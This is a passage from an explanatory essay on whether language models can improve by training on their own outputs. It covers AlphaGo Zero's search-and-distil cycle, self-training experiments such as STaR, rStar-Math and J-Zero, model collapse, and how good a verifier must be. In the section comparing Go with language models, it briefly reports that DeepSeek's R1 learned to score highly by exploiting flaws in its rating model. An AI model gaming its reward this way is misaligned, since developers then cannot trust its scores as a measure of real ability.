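Anthony and colleagues identify two factors that set the pace of the cycle. One is how far the search improves on the network, which caps what the next network can learn in a round. The other is how much of that improvement the next network absorbs. Roughly:

gain per round = (search's lead over the network) × (share of the lead that training transfers)

With a lead of 1,000 Elo points and a transfer of one tenth, the network gains 100 points per round. If neither number changes, progress is steady rather than accelerating. For the gains to grow, a better network would have to widen the search's lead or absorb a larger share of it. If either number falls towards zero, progress stops.

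AlphaGo Zero's progress eventually slowed. According to Forethought, after 40 days the network could no longer meaningfully improve its predictions of its own search. Silver and colleagues don't explain why. At the end, the search was still rated 2,130 points above the network. Some of that gap came from giving the search five seconds per move, up from 0.4 in training, but the gap is so large that the search had probably not run out of better moves to find. Progress more likely slowed because a network of fixed size could not learn much more of what the search found.

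A network may not be able to learn a shortcut to everything a search can find. In Go, for example, a ladder is a chase that can run diagonally across the board, and a player has to follow it move by move to see whether the chased stones will be captured. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them surprisingly late in training.

This limit may affect reasoning models differently. AlphaGo Zero's network had to compress a search into a single immediate judgment, while DeepSeek's student models learned to write out the long reasoning trace, including the intermediate steps. That makes the teacher's ability easier to learn. But because the student already reasons at length, the developer needs some further form of amplification before the student can learn anything from another round.

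### The ladder argument for language models

Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote Forethought's essay, argued in February 2025 that language models might improve in the same way. A model such as GPT-4o would go through the cycle described in the first section, with long reasoning in place of tree search. He suggested that a round might take much less time than the wait between major pre-training runs, and that the final model might be very capable even without amplification. With AlphaGo Zero, a small team had achieved "take-off" this way in a narrow domain, but with language models the ability that improved might be general intelligence.

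Ord did not claim that this would work. He listed several ways it could fail:

- The process might reach a plateau quickly.
- Each new model might need many more weights than the last to absorb what the amplified model could do.
- Each round might take too long, or the climb might need too many rounds.
- The engineering obstacles might take years to overcome.
- It might work in some domains, such as mathematics and coding, and not in others.

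If the explanation above is right, AlphaGo Zero plateaued because its network was too small to absorb more. DeepMind generated games in batches of 25,000. Counting each batch as a round, the 29 million games took 1,160 rounds, or about one every 50 minutes for 40 days. A language model that needed as many rounds, at a week each, would take about 22 years. It might need far fewer, since it would start from what it learned in pre-training rather than from random play, but nobody can infer the number from Go.

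### Where the comparison holds

AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of Go, so it could work out what position would follow from any move and who had won a game. A commenter on *Planning in LLMs*, an essay comparing AlphaGo with language models, argues that this made computation equivalent to data, because everything about Go follows from the rules and a longer search uncovers more of it.

Formal mathematics has the same property, since a proof checker can check whether each step is legal and whether the proof is complete. Ordinary mathematics problems have it only in part, because a verifier that compares final answers can accept bad reasoning, as in the counting problem from the first section. A computer can run any program and record exactly what happened, but a test suite covers only the cases its writers thought to include. A business plan or a history essay has no rules for calculating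 the consequences or the score. The commenter infers that a model training on its own text gains no information about the outside world and only learns to reach its best existing answers faster.

A model's own judgment might substitute for exact rules. A participant in the discussion of *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs* suggests that a model may be able to recognise a good poem or a successful software fix that it could not yet produce. Its judgments of finished work could then train a second model to score individual steps, and those scores would guide the first model. This might extend the cycle well beyond mathematics and code. But even a usually accurate judge is much weaker than exact rules, because heavy training tends to exploit the judge's mistakes. DeepSeek saw this when R1 learned to get high scores by exploiting flaws in its rating model.

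Self-play also gave AlphaGo Zero an opponent that was always about as strong as itself. Each side won about half the games, so the results stayed informative at every level. As Steiner noted, even two players making random moves produce a winner, so the cycle could start from random play. RLVR on a fixed set of problems has neither advantage. It needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, so somebody has to supply harder ones as the model improves. In mathematics and code, a model can write new problems for itself, but it has to make them solvable and useful, which the rules of Go do automatically. In open-ended work, it is often unclear what a slightly harder version of a task would be. A similar cycle can work without an opponent. DeepMind's later program MuZero used one in single-player video games, where the game set the difficulty.

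The search is harder to replace. In Go, looking ahead almost always improves on the network's first choice, and it does so one move at a time. Eric Jang, an AI researcher who had been building his own Go program, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 why this matters. In his example, two equally strong players play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one of them wins 51 because of a single better move. If training simply reinforces the winner's play, that move is the only useful lesson among 30,000, and nothing distinguishes it from the rest. Tree search avoids this problem by proposing a better target for each position. Reinforcement learning for language models is closer to rewarding the winner, because the verifier judges the whole attempt.

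Tree search doesn't transfer easily to text. The formula that guides it depends on counting visits to each move, and Jang points out that a language model will probably never sample the same continuation twice. A search built for Go might also favour obvious thoughts that are correct but don't lead to a solution. He thinks looking ahead could still return in another form, and that it suits mathematics better than business negotiation, because in mathematics one can back up from a failed line of argument and try another.

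For now, language models have a cruder form of amplification that works well where there is a good verifier. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of four, the chance that at least one of four independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, and the verifier can pick out the right one. Without a verifier, the developer would have no dependable way to choose among the four answers. Amplification therefore reliably improves on a single attempt in mathematics and code, where answers can be verified, provided the model succeeds at least occasionally. In open-ended work, longer reasoning may help, but it isn't guaranteed to.

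Finally, AlphaGo Zero had only one skill to improve. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, observes that people tend to measure a Go program's success on a single axis. A general model has no such axis, and R1-Zero improved at mathematics but wrote poorly. The cycle can make progress in mathematics and in code because each is narrow, but that doesn't establish that the progress will spread to other skills.

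AlphaGo Zero is also a poor guide to what might follow a plateau, because it could only play Go. However strong it became, it could not help DeepMind design a better network, so its data loop had no connection to the research loop. A language model that improves at programming and mathematics can help write training code and test new designs, including designs that let its successor learn more. Even if the cycle levels off in Go, in a language model it might therefore contribute to research that raises the next plateau.

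## What happens when a language model is trained repeatedly on its own solutions?

Most experiments with language models have run between two and ten rounds, compared with about a thousand for AlphaGo Zero. On most tests, the first round brought the biggest gain. Nearly all of these experiments use models much smaller than frontier models, but they are still the most direct evidence on whether later rounds of the data loop add more or less than earlier ones.

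### The first loops

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran the basic loop on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. The model wrote reasoning and an answer for each question in a training set. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on it, and had the new model attempt the questions again. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5%. A version of GPT-3 thirty times as large as GPT-J, fine-tuned to answer directly, scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, GPT-J improved only from 3.1% to 10.7% after dozens of rounds.

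The loop stalls because the model learns nothing from questions it never gets right. To fix this, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning as if the model had found it unaided. This raised the final CommonsenseQA score from 68.8% to 72.5% but made little difference on GSM8K. When a team at Google DeepMind later tried the same method, it produced many more solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning.

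In one *STaR* experiment, each round of training made further progress possible in the next. Without hints, GPT-J was generally bad at adding numbers of a given length until it was good at adding numbers one digit shorter. With hints, and after training on longer sums, it solved many sums of nine and ten digits, lengths it had never seen in training. A compounding loop would need this kind of progress, but addition is unusually favourable because the same procedure works at every length.

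*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) tested the loop, under the name ReST-EM, on Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. For each problem in the MATH training set, the model wrote 32 solutions. The researchers kept up to ten correct ones and fine-tuned the original model on them. The largest model scored 41.0% on new MATH problems after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%, so repeating the loop beat sampling more at the start by less than two points.

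On programming problems, the second round made the model worse. Its accuracy kept rising on the training problems but not on new ones, and Singh and colleagues suspect that it was overfitting to a set of only 2,342 problems. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), repeated training of this kind also often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy. That would be a particular problem for a developer who wanted to use the model's confidence in place of a verifier.

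### Gains by round

In most such loops the dataset grows each round, so later gains might come from more data rather than a better teacher. Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, ruled this out by using the same number of examples each round. They trained models from Google's open Gemma 2 family on 2,000 of their own correct GSM8K solutions, then discarded those and had the new model write the next 2,000. For CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, they used 1,000 per round.

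*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added a much stronger form of amplification, in which the model solved problems through Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo Zero used. The model wrote each step as a sentence with Python code, and the search dropped any step whose code failed to run. Steps that often led to correct final answers earned higher scores. In each round, the Microsoft team fine-tuned a model on the two best-scoring correct solutions to each problem. They also trained a second model to judge individual steps, and from the third round it guided the search that produced the training data.

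The table shows the gains in percentage points. The model had one try at each problem, except where the table mentions search. "Qwen 7B" is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model in the *rStar-Math* experiment. OlympiadBench is a set of olympiad-level problems.

| Model and test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, GSM8K | 41.9 | +10.6 | +3.5 | +0.9 | +0.7 | 57.6 |
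| Gemma 9B, GSM8K | 66.4 | +14.7 | +1.2 | +0.1 | – | 82.4 |
| Gemma 9B, CodeContests | 5.1 | +2.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 | – | 7.9 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 58.8 | +10.8 | +4.0 | +2.2 | +2.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen 7B, OlympiadBench | 21.8 | +12.9 | +4.3 | +5.1 | +3.0 | 47.1 |
| Qwen 7B, AIME 2024 | 0.0 | +3.3 | +6.7 | +6.7 | +10.0 | 26.7 |
| Qwen 7B with search, MATH | 58.8 | +16.4 | +11.4 | +0.4 | +2.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen 7B with search, AIME 2024 | 0.0 | +10.0 | +33.3 | +3.3 | +3.3 | 50.0 |

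For the Gemma models on GSM8K, the first round produced two thirds of the total gain for the smaller model and over 90% for the larger. Some of that gain may come from learning the answer format, which a model can do quickly, rather than from better reasoning, because Costello and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it was also in the right format. The last gains are too small to mean much on a test of 500 questions.

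Still, the loop did more than a single round could. Two rounds on its own solutions took Gemma 2B to 56.0%, while the best it achieved in one round, with any amount of its own data, was 54.8%. One round on 2,000 solutions from the 9B model, which is more than four times its size, took it to 54.0%. Filtering out wrong solutions was essential, as the first round reached only 45.1% when they were left in.

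Only part of Qwen's gain came from training on its own solutions. In round one, the training solutions came from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a model with 236 billion weights, so the first-round gain is ordinary distillation from a stronger teacher. Self-training in rounds two to four added 8.8 points on MATH. By the end, Qwen 7B without search beat the DeepSeek model on five of seven tests, though not on GSM8K or on AMC 2023, another American contest. The abstract reports large gains for a second small model, Phi3-mini, and the full results cover four models, but only Qwen2.5-Math-7B went through the rounds. The other three learned from the data it produced in the last round.

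Qwen 7B's single-try AIME score is the only row in which the gains grew. The model solved none of the 30 problems at first, then one, three, five and eight. But the researchers also strengthened the search between rounds. They doubled the number of search attempts per problem in round two and added the step-judging model in round three. In round four they gave unsolved problems 64 extra attempts, and up to 128 if those failed. The step-judging model was a product of earlier rounds, so the loop contributed to the gains. But the researchers chose to add the extra computing, and nobody knows what the AIME gains would have been without it.

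Guan and colleagues also tested how much the search mattered. They fine-tuned the base model on solutions that the round-three model had written without search, selected by rejection sampling. The fine-tuned model scored 73.4% on MATH, below the 75.8% of the model that wrote the solutions. When the base model was fine-tuned on solutions found by search instead, it scored 78.4%. In the terms used for AlphaGo Zero, rejection sampling no longer put the teacher far enough ahead of the student to make another round worthwhile on this test.

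The team stopped after four rounds because the model had solved 90% of the 747,000 training problems. They checked 20 of the unsolved problems by hand and found that 19 were labelled with wrong answers. The experiment therefore ended for lack of sound problems, so it cannot show where the model would have stopped improving.

Outside help like the DeepSeek model's is common in work on self-improvement. In *REL*, Simonds, Lau and Bandi (2024) tried to teach a model the exploratory reasoning seen in o1. Prompting alone produced only a superficial imitation, so they began with 100 solutions that people had worked through aloud and then edited with AI help. They trained smaller models on GPT-4o's solutions because the small models' own solutions were poor. An experiment like this shows that a loop can run once it has a good start, but not that a model can improve by itself.

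### New ability, or more reliable answers?

As with the distilled students, a higher score after self-training may come from new ability or only from greater consistency. Researchers try to tell these apart by comparing pass@1, the share of problems a model solves on a single attempt, with pass@k, the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of at least one success is

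1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose that a test has ten problems and that an untrained model solves each of them in 30% of attempts. After training, it solves eight of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other two. Its pass@1 has risen from 30% to 72%. But with five or more attempts per problem, the untrained model solves more problems than the trained one. With 20 attempts, it solves practically all ten, while the trained model still solves eight. In this example, training has made the model much more useful but slightly reduced the range of problems it can solve.

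Yue and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in models trained with RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models caught up when allowed many. This suggests that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, reports gains over the base model that remain even with many attempts, as does some later work. Both findings could be right, since a short run on familiar problems may only sharpen existing skills, while a longer and more varied run could build on them.

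The loop experiments give some support to each side. Singh and colleagues found that their trained PaLM 2 model beat its base model at every k they tried, with the largest gap at k = 1. In the Gemma 2B experiment, the first round raised pass@20 from 76.0% to 83.0%, which is 35 more questions out of 500. The next three rounds together added one more question but raised pass@1 by another five points. So the first round extended the range of problems the model could solve, and later rounds mostly made it more consistent within that range. Similarly, in Alibaba's Qwen3 result, described earlier, reinforcement learning raised the single-try score but left the share solved in 64 attempts unchanged.

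Costello and colleagues also trained Gemma 2B on solutions written by people, with almost the opposite effect to self-training. With 6,000 of these solutions, pass@20 rose to 85.6%, higher than in any round of self-training, but pass@1 reached only 44.0%. The difference in pass@20 is about a dozen questions, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that training on outside text can give a model methods it would not have come up with, while training on its own filtered text makes it use its best methods more often.

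If later rounds only make a model more consistent, pass@1 can rise no higher than the share of problems the model could already solve in many attempts. Gemma 2B's gains had nearly stopped well below that limit, with pass@1 at 57.6% and pass@20 at 83.2%, so the limit can't be the only thing that slows these loops down.

Pass@k is also an imperfect test of ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 63% chance of hitting a given answer within 1,000 attempts. When a base model catches up only after a huge number of attempts, and the verifier checks only the final answer, some of its successes may be luck. With a small k, the test can instead miss a real ability, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 2% chance of solving it in 20.

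More importantly for the data loop, greater consistency can let a model solve problems it almost never solved before. Suppose a problem needs three steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten, so it solves the whole problem once in 1,000 attempts. A developer who samples 32 solutions, as Singh and colleagues did, has a 3% chance of finding a correct one to train on. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to one in two, the model solves the problem one time in eight and can start learning from it. GPT-J's progress from shorter to longer sums looks like an example. So even if Yue and colleagues are right about a single training run, several rounds on progressively harder problems might still achieve what one round could not.

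### When the model also sets the problems

That would require a supply of harder problems, and a fixed training set eventually runs out of them. Several groups have tried having the model write its own problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model both proposes coding tasks and solves them. The tasks include predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing a program that fits some examples. Running the code shows whether each answer is right, so the researchers need no human-written problems or solutions.

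R-Zero, another 2025 system, extends self-play to problems whose answers can't be checked by running code. It makes two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that answers them. R-Zero samples several answers from the Solver and treats the most common one as correct. The Challenger learns to write problems that the Solver gets right only some of the time.

Taking a vote works only while the Solver's most common answer is usually right. If four answers in ten are correct and the other six share the same mistake, training rewards the mistake. Since the Challenger keeps producing harder problems, this is likely to happen more often in later rounds.

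In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) compared their system of the same name with R-Zero and a successor called G-Zero. Both older systems peaked at the second round and then got worse. J-Zero was still improving when the experiment ended at the tenth round.

J-Zero adds a third model, the Judge, which scores the Solver's answers. The Challenger's reward for writing a problem is

1 − (the Solver's average score) − (a penalty for repetition)

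The Solver then trains on the problems where its scores vary most. Next, the Judge trains on pairs of answers that the researchers have ranked in advance. In one kind of pair, the Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's, because only the Solver has practised answering. In the other kind, the Challenger splits a problem into parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the results into an answer that should be better than one the Solver wrote in a single pass. The researchers use this second method, Christiano's amplification, to raise the Judge's standard.

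The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion weights. The first column of scores covers 11 tests with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and general reasoning. The second covers three tests of open-ended work, such as creative writing, which another language model grades.

| Training | Checkable tests | Open-ended tests | Course over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
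| None | 44.9 | 9.6 | – |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 | peaks at round 2 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 | peaks at round 2 |
| J-Zero with a fixed Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 | levels off after round 3 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 | still rising at round 10 |

The version with a fixed Judge achieved 7.8 points of J-Zero's 9.5-point gain on the checkable tests. That Judge was a reward model with 8 billion weights that other researchers had trained on a large collection of preferences. So "zero data" describes the problems and answers, but not the standard the system uses to mark them. Letting the Judge learn kept the loop going after round three and helped most on the open-ended tests.

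Chu and colleagues also measured whether amplification became more effective as the model improved. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the combined answers with the ones written in a single pass. In the first round, it rated the combined answer better only 21% of the time, because the Solver was too weak to answer the parts reliably. That share rose above half from the fourth round and later reached 70 to 80%. Amplification therefore seems to have become more effective as the Solver improved, which is one way a loop could speed up. But J-Zero's gains on the checkable tests averaged less than one point per round, compared with more than two in R-Zero's two good rounds. J-Zero kept improving for longer, but there is no sign that its improvement sped up.

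Its ten rounds were also very short. The Solver trained for 15 steps in each, or 150 in all, while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps in what counts as a single stage. Ten rounds without a plateau might therefore involve less training than one round of another experiment, so researchers can't compare loops by counting rounds alone.

Other successors to R-Zero bring in more information from outside. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the Challenger a few human-written examples and mixes human problems into the Solver's training. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to answer questions using a search engine, which supplies the facts. As its Solver improves, the model that writes the questions gets less reward for easy ones, which pushes it towards questions that take several searches to answer.

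### From small models to the frontier

When researchers repeated the same procedure on the same kind of problem, the gains usually shrank quickly. Gemma 2B was still getting more than 40% of questions wrong when its gains fell below one point, so the slowdown wasn't caused by scores nearing 100%. The loops that kept improving had something added along the way, such as a stronger search in *rStar-Math* or a Judge that learned in J-Zero. Apart from arithmetic addition, where GPT-J could reuse one procedure for numbers of every length, these experiments show no clear case of gains that grew without such a change.

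The leading laboratories publish no scores by round, so it is unclear how far these results apply to them. A frontier model might keep improving for more rounds, because it starts with more knowledge and its developer can obtain far more problems than the few thousand that PaLM 2 overfitted. Singh and colleagues found that the largest PaLM 2 model gained 6.3 points on MATH over the whole process, while a smaller one gained 5.9. However, Gemma 9B levelled off sooner than Gemma 2B. Frontier models have also already had extensive reinforcement learning, which may have used up the large first-round gains that make the small experiments look impressive. Chu and colleagues note that they did not test J-Zero on models that already write long reasoning traces.

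The closest public evidence from a large developer comes from Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024. According to Costello and colleagues, data from the version with 405 billion weights improved Meta's smaller models, but the large model got worse when trained on its own unfiltered outputs. Meta then added filtering and further training on preferences. Like the small experiments, this supports the need for filtering, but it doesn't show what a second or third filtered round would have added at that size.

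Each of these experiments also kept the same base model throughout. Passing the traces to a stronger successor, as Branwen proposed, might restart gains that had levelled off. Only the company could tell how much of the improvement came from the traces, for example by training the new base model both with and without them.

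## Where can new knowledge come from if a model writes its own training data?

A sound theorem shows that a model that receives nothing from outside can't gain information by training on its own text. The theorem is the basis for a common objection to self-training, that a model can't learn anything from its own text that it didn't already know, and the slowdown in most self-training loops fits that objection. But the theorem doesn't apply to models that receive outside input, and it doesn't account for how hard it can be to extract what a model already contains.

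### The data processing inequality

Let X be a fact about the world, Y the data that a model learned from, and Z the text it goes on to write. If the model's only evidence about X comes from Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In plain words, processing data can't add information about the world that wasn't in the data. If a model's training data contains no evidence about which of two drugs works better, the model can write a million essays comparing them and train on those essays, but it still won't know which works better.

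But a model can still work out what its data imply. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) uses the example of a list of digits that are all 0 except for a single 1. If the list has eight digits, it contains three bits of information about the position of the 1. Someone who reads only the first four digits gets two of those bits on average. Reading the rest gives the reader the remaining information without adding anything to the list.

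Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, think self-training helps language models in a similar way. A model can easily calculate the probability it assigns to a finished answer, but finding the most probable answer may be infeasible because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. A model that writes one token at a time can therefore miss its most probable answer. In their tests, sampling 50 answers and keeping the most probable one often beat choosing the most probable token at each step. They use the term "sharpening" for training a model to produce such answers directly.

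Sharpening by filtering has a price, which depends on

C = average over questions of 1 / (probability that the model writes its top-rated answer)

The number of samples the developer needs grows with C. If the model writes the top-rated answer once in 1,000 attempts, the developer needs on the order of 1,000 attempts per question. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the original model and scores the results needs this many. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers sometimes needs fewer.

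Branwen writes in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* that the inequality "means much less than meets the eye". One of his examples is a model that learns chess from games played by Stockfish, a strong chess program. As in Go, everything in those games follows from the rules, but the games contain the results of a great deal of computation, and a model that learns from them can play well without searching.

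His other examples add information from outside the model. When a person picks the best of 1,024 outputs, the choice adds up to 10 bits. When someone asks a model to summarise private documents, the summary may record facts that no other model will ever have access to. The inequality still holds in these cases, but the old model is not the only source of the training text.

In RLVR the outside source is the verifier, and it supplies little information. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit. Apart from the problems themselves, the answer checks in R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts could have added no more than 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes, while the pre-training text ran to 14.8 trillion tokens. This fits the view that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model acquired earlier, so a developer can't expect a model to learn many new facts from verdicts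 alone.

### What happens without a verifier

Suppose a developer trains a successor to imitate everything the current model writes, good or bad. If Q is the current model's distribution over texts and R is the successor's, the average training loss is

H(Q) + D(Q ‖ R)

H(Q), the entropy of the current model's output, doesn't depend on the successor. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when R equals Q. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy, and Zenil and colleagues conclude that neutral self-imitation has no built-in direction of improvement.

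A real successor would be worse than a copy, because it learns from a limited sample. If the model writes 1,000 solutions, and on average one in 1,000 uses an unusual method, the chance that the method doesn't appear in the sample is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. The successor then never sees the method and can't pass it on. If the method does appear, the successor uses it about as often as it appeared, so it could still be lost in the next sample. The chance that it has vanished is about 53% after two rounds, 73% after five and 84% after ten.

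The loss would barely show up in averages. One measure of diversity is the chance that two randomly chosen solutions use different methods. Zenil and colleagues show that this kind of resampling lowers that chance by an average of one part in 1,000 per round, or 1% after ten rounds.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues named this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Rare cases disappear first, and the output may eventually look little like the original data. The main cause is limited samples, but errors also arise when the network can't represent the data exactly or the training method learns it imperfectly.

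They tested this by fine-tuning a language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia text. Each model then wrote an artificial dataset of the same size to train the next one. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, rose from 20 to 28 over the generations. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, performance fell only slightly. Each round of fine-tuning started from a pre-trained model, so going back to a base model, as DeepSeek did with V3-Base, doesn't by itself prevent the damage.

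### Keeping the original data

Shumailov's first experiment discarded the original text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with keeping all earlier data and adding each model's output to it. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. Error on unseen stories rose from round to round when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when new stories were added to the old ones.

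They also analysed a much simpler case, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to the previous model's output. If replacing the data adds an error e each round, the total after n rounds is ne. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is only one part in n of the total, and the squared error it adds shrinks as 1/n²:

e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) < 1.65e

After ten rounds, the error is 10e if each new synthetic dataset replaces the earlier data and 1.55e if it is added to the earlier data. If the developer discards the original data but makes each new synthetic dataset bigger than the last, the error grows more slowly but still without limit.

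The original data needn't come from people. In Gerstgrasser's experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the data trace back only to stable sources. In ordinary distillation, a fixed teacher is such a source.

But accumulation has limits. Image models in the same study still got slowly worse, and the faces they generated lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that too much accumulated synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained on the real data alone. Results are hard to compare, partly because researchers define collapse differently. *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions, some of which conflict.

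Branwen dismisses the collapse results as irrelevant to real training, because no developer discards all real data and trains only on random outputs. His description fits the published recipes for reasoning models, but the safeguard is sometimes filtering rather than real data. For R1, DeepSeek used a model to generate the reasoning samples and relied on filtering them. Keeping old data can only stop a model from getting worse, so improvement requires some way to tell good outputs from bad.

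### How good does the verifier have to be?

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 20% of them correct, and a verifier accepts 95% of the correct ones. The quality of the training data then depends mainly on how many wrong answers the verifier accepts.

| | 10% of wrong answers accepted | 40% of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers kept (of 200) | 190 | 190 |
| Wrong answers kept (of 800) | 80 | 320 |
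| Share of kept answers that are correct | 70% | 37% |

If a is the model's accuracy, φ the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts and ψ the share of wrong ones, then

share correct = aφ / (aφ + (1 − a)ψ)

When most answers are wrong, the developer gains more by lowering ψ, the share of wrong answers accepted, than by raising φ, the share of correct answers accepted. With ψ at 10%, accepting every correct answer would only improve the data from 70% correct to 71%, while halving ψ would improve it to 83%.

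Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated when such data are good enough in a simplified setting with two possible labels and unlimited data. Training succeeds completely if the model's error rate is below

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and fails completely if it is above. This amounts to requiring that more than half of the kept labels are correct. In the example the error rate is 80%, and p* is 90% for the stricter verifier and 70% for the looser one, so the first would succeed and the second would fail.

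This threshold is probably too pessimistic for mathematics, though. With only two labels, all the wrong answers to a question are the same, but wrong answers to a mathematics problem often differ, so a student may learn the correct answer even if it makes up less than half of the data.

Feng and colleagues' experiment supports this. They trained a small network to compute eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix, and it got about 20% right. A new network trained on 10 million of its unfiltered answers, 50 times the original dataset, performed worse than the original. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. They also tried noisy filters that kept every correct answer and some of the wrong ones. The new network beat the original when the filter let through no more than about half of the wrong answers. At that threshold, only about a third of the training data was correct.

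A stronger model isn't always a better filter. In another experiment, Llama 2 wrote news summaries, and either Llama 2 itself or the stronger Llama 3 selected the best ones for training. Training on Llama 3's selection worked about as well as training on a random one, while training on Llama 2's produced a model better than the original. The selected summaries covered many articles that weren't in Llama 2's fine-tuning data, so the articles also added new information to the loop.

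Running more rounds is unlikely to make up for a mediocre verifier, because verifiers tend to make systematic mistakes. Suppose the stricter verifier accepts only the 10% of wrong answers that contain a particular subtle error. After one round, a student that imitates the kept answers perfectly goes from 20% to 70% correct, but all its remaining wrong answers contain that error. In the second round, the verifier accepts every one of them and still rejects 5% of the correct answers, so the student drops to 69%. If the verifier instead accepted a fresh, random 10% of wrong answers each time, the second round would bring the student to 96%.

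Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove a more general result of this kind for linear models. Filtering makes the data less noisy but pulls the model towards what the verifier judges correct, and after enough rounds the model converges there. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges, but not where. Early gains therefore level off and may reverse unless the verifier is unbiased.

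A model can still end up much better than it started if the verifier contains much more information than the model does. The same researchers trained an image model on only 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of training on its own output, filtered by the verifier, its digits looked comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000 images in the collection. Without the filter, the images degenerated. The model had in effect learned about handwriting from the verifier's decisions.

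### Can a model verify its own work?

Where there is no answer key and no better model to act as verifier, the developer can ask the model to grade its own outputs. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure whether this is worthwhile with the generation–verification gap:

gap = average quality of the outputs after filtering − average quality of all outputs

In the table above, the gap is 50 percentage points for the stricter verifier and 17 for the looser one. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has a gap of zero, however many outputs it checks. A round of training should improve the model by about the size of the gap, minus whatever the student fails to learn, so it helps only if the verifier tends to favour the model's better outputs over its worse ones. Even the model's own probabilities can serve as the verifier, as in sharpening, if the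 model tends to give its better answers higher probabilities.

Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had models grade them. On trivia questions, the gap was always below one percentage point. The largest Qwen 2 model answered 41% correctly but could hardly tell which of its answers were correct. Checking a fact requires much the same knowledge as stating it, so a model that has never learned a fact is no better at checking it than at stating it.

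The result was very different for small sudoku puzzles, where checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. Filtering raised the accuracy of the Qwen 2 model with 72 billion weights from 9% to 26%, but the versions with 7 billion weights or fewer gained practically nothing because they couldn't reliably check a grid. So even when a task is easier to verify than to solve, filtering helps only if the model is good enough at verifying it.

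On mathematics problems, with a suitable grading method, models pre-trained with more compute had a larger gap relative to their remaining room for improvement. This could matter for compounding, because a bigger base model might get more out of self-training. The researchers conjecture that each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount to this relative gap. If so, the benefit would grow much more slowly than the compute.

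However, the gain didn't last for more rounds in larger models. For models with 7 to 72 billion weights, the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds. The share of questions a model solved at least once in many attempts also declined. Song and colleagues suggest that the models rejected rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones. So a self-graded loop can lose unusual methods much as an unfiltered one does. All these models predate current reasoning models, which may be better at checking their work.

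### Self-training and the singularity

In the subtitle of their paper, Zenil and colleagues say that self-improvement and the singularity "are not near" without what they call symbolic model synthesis. The singularity is the idea that machines able to improve their own design would set off runaway progress. They argue that generating more text from a model isn't a step towards this, because the text doesn't determine what would make the next model better. If one family of models both writes and judges the data, a rising score may only reflect increasing agreement between the models.

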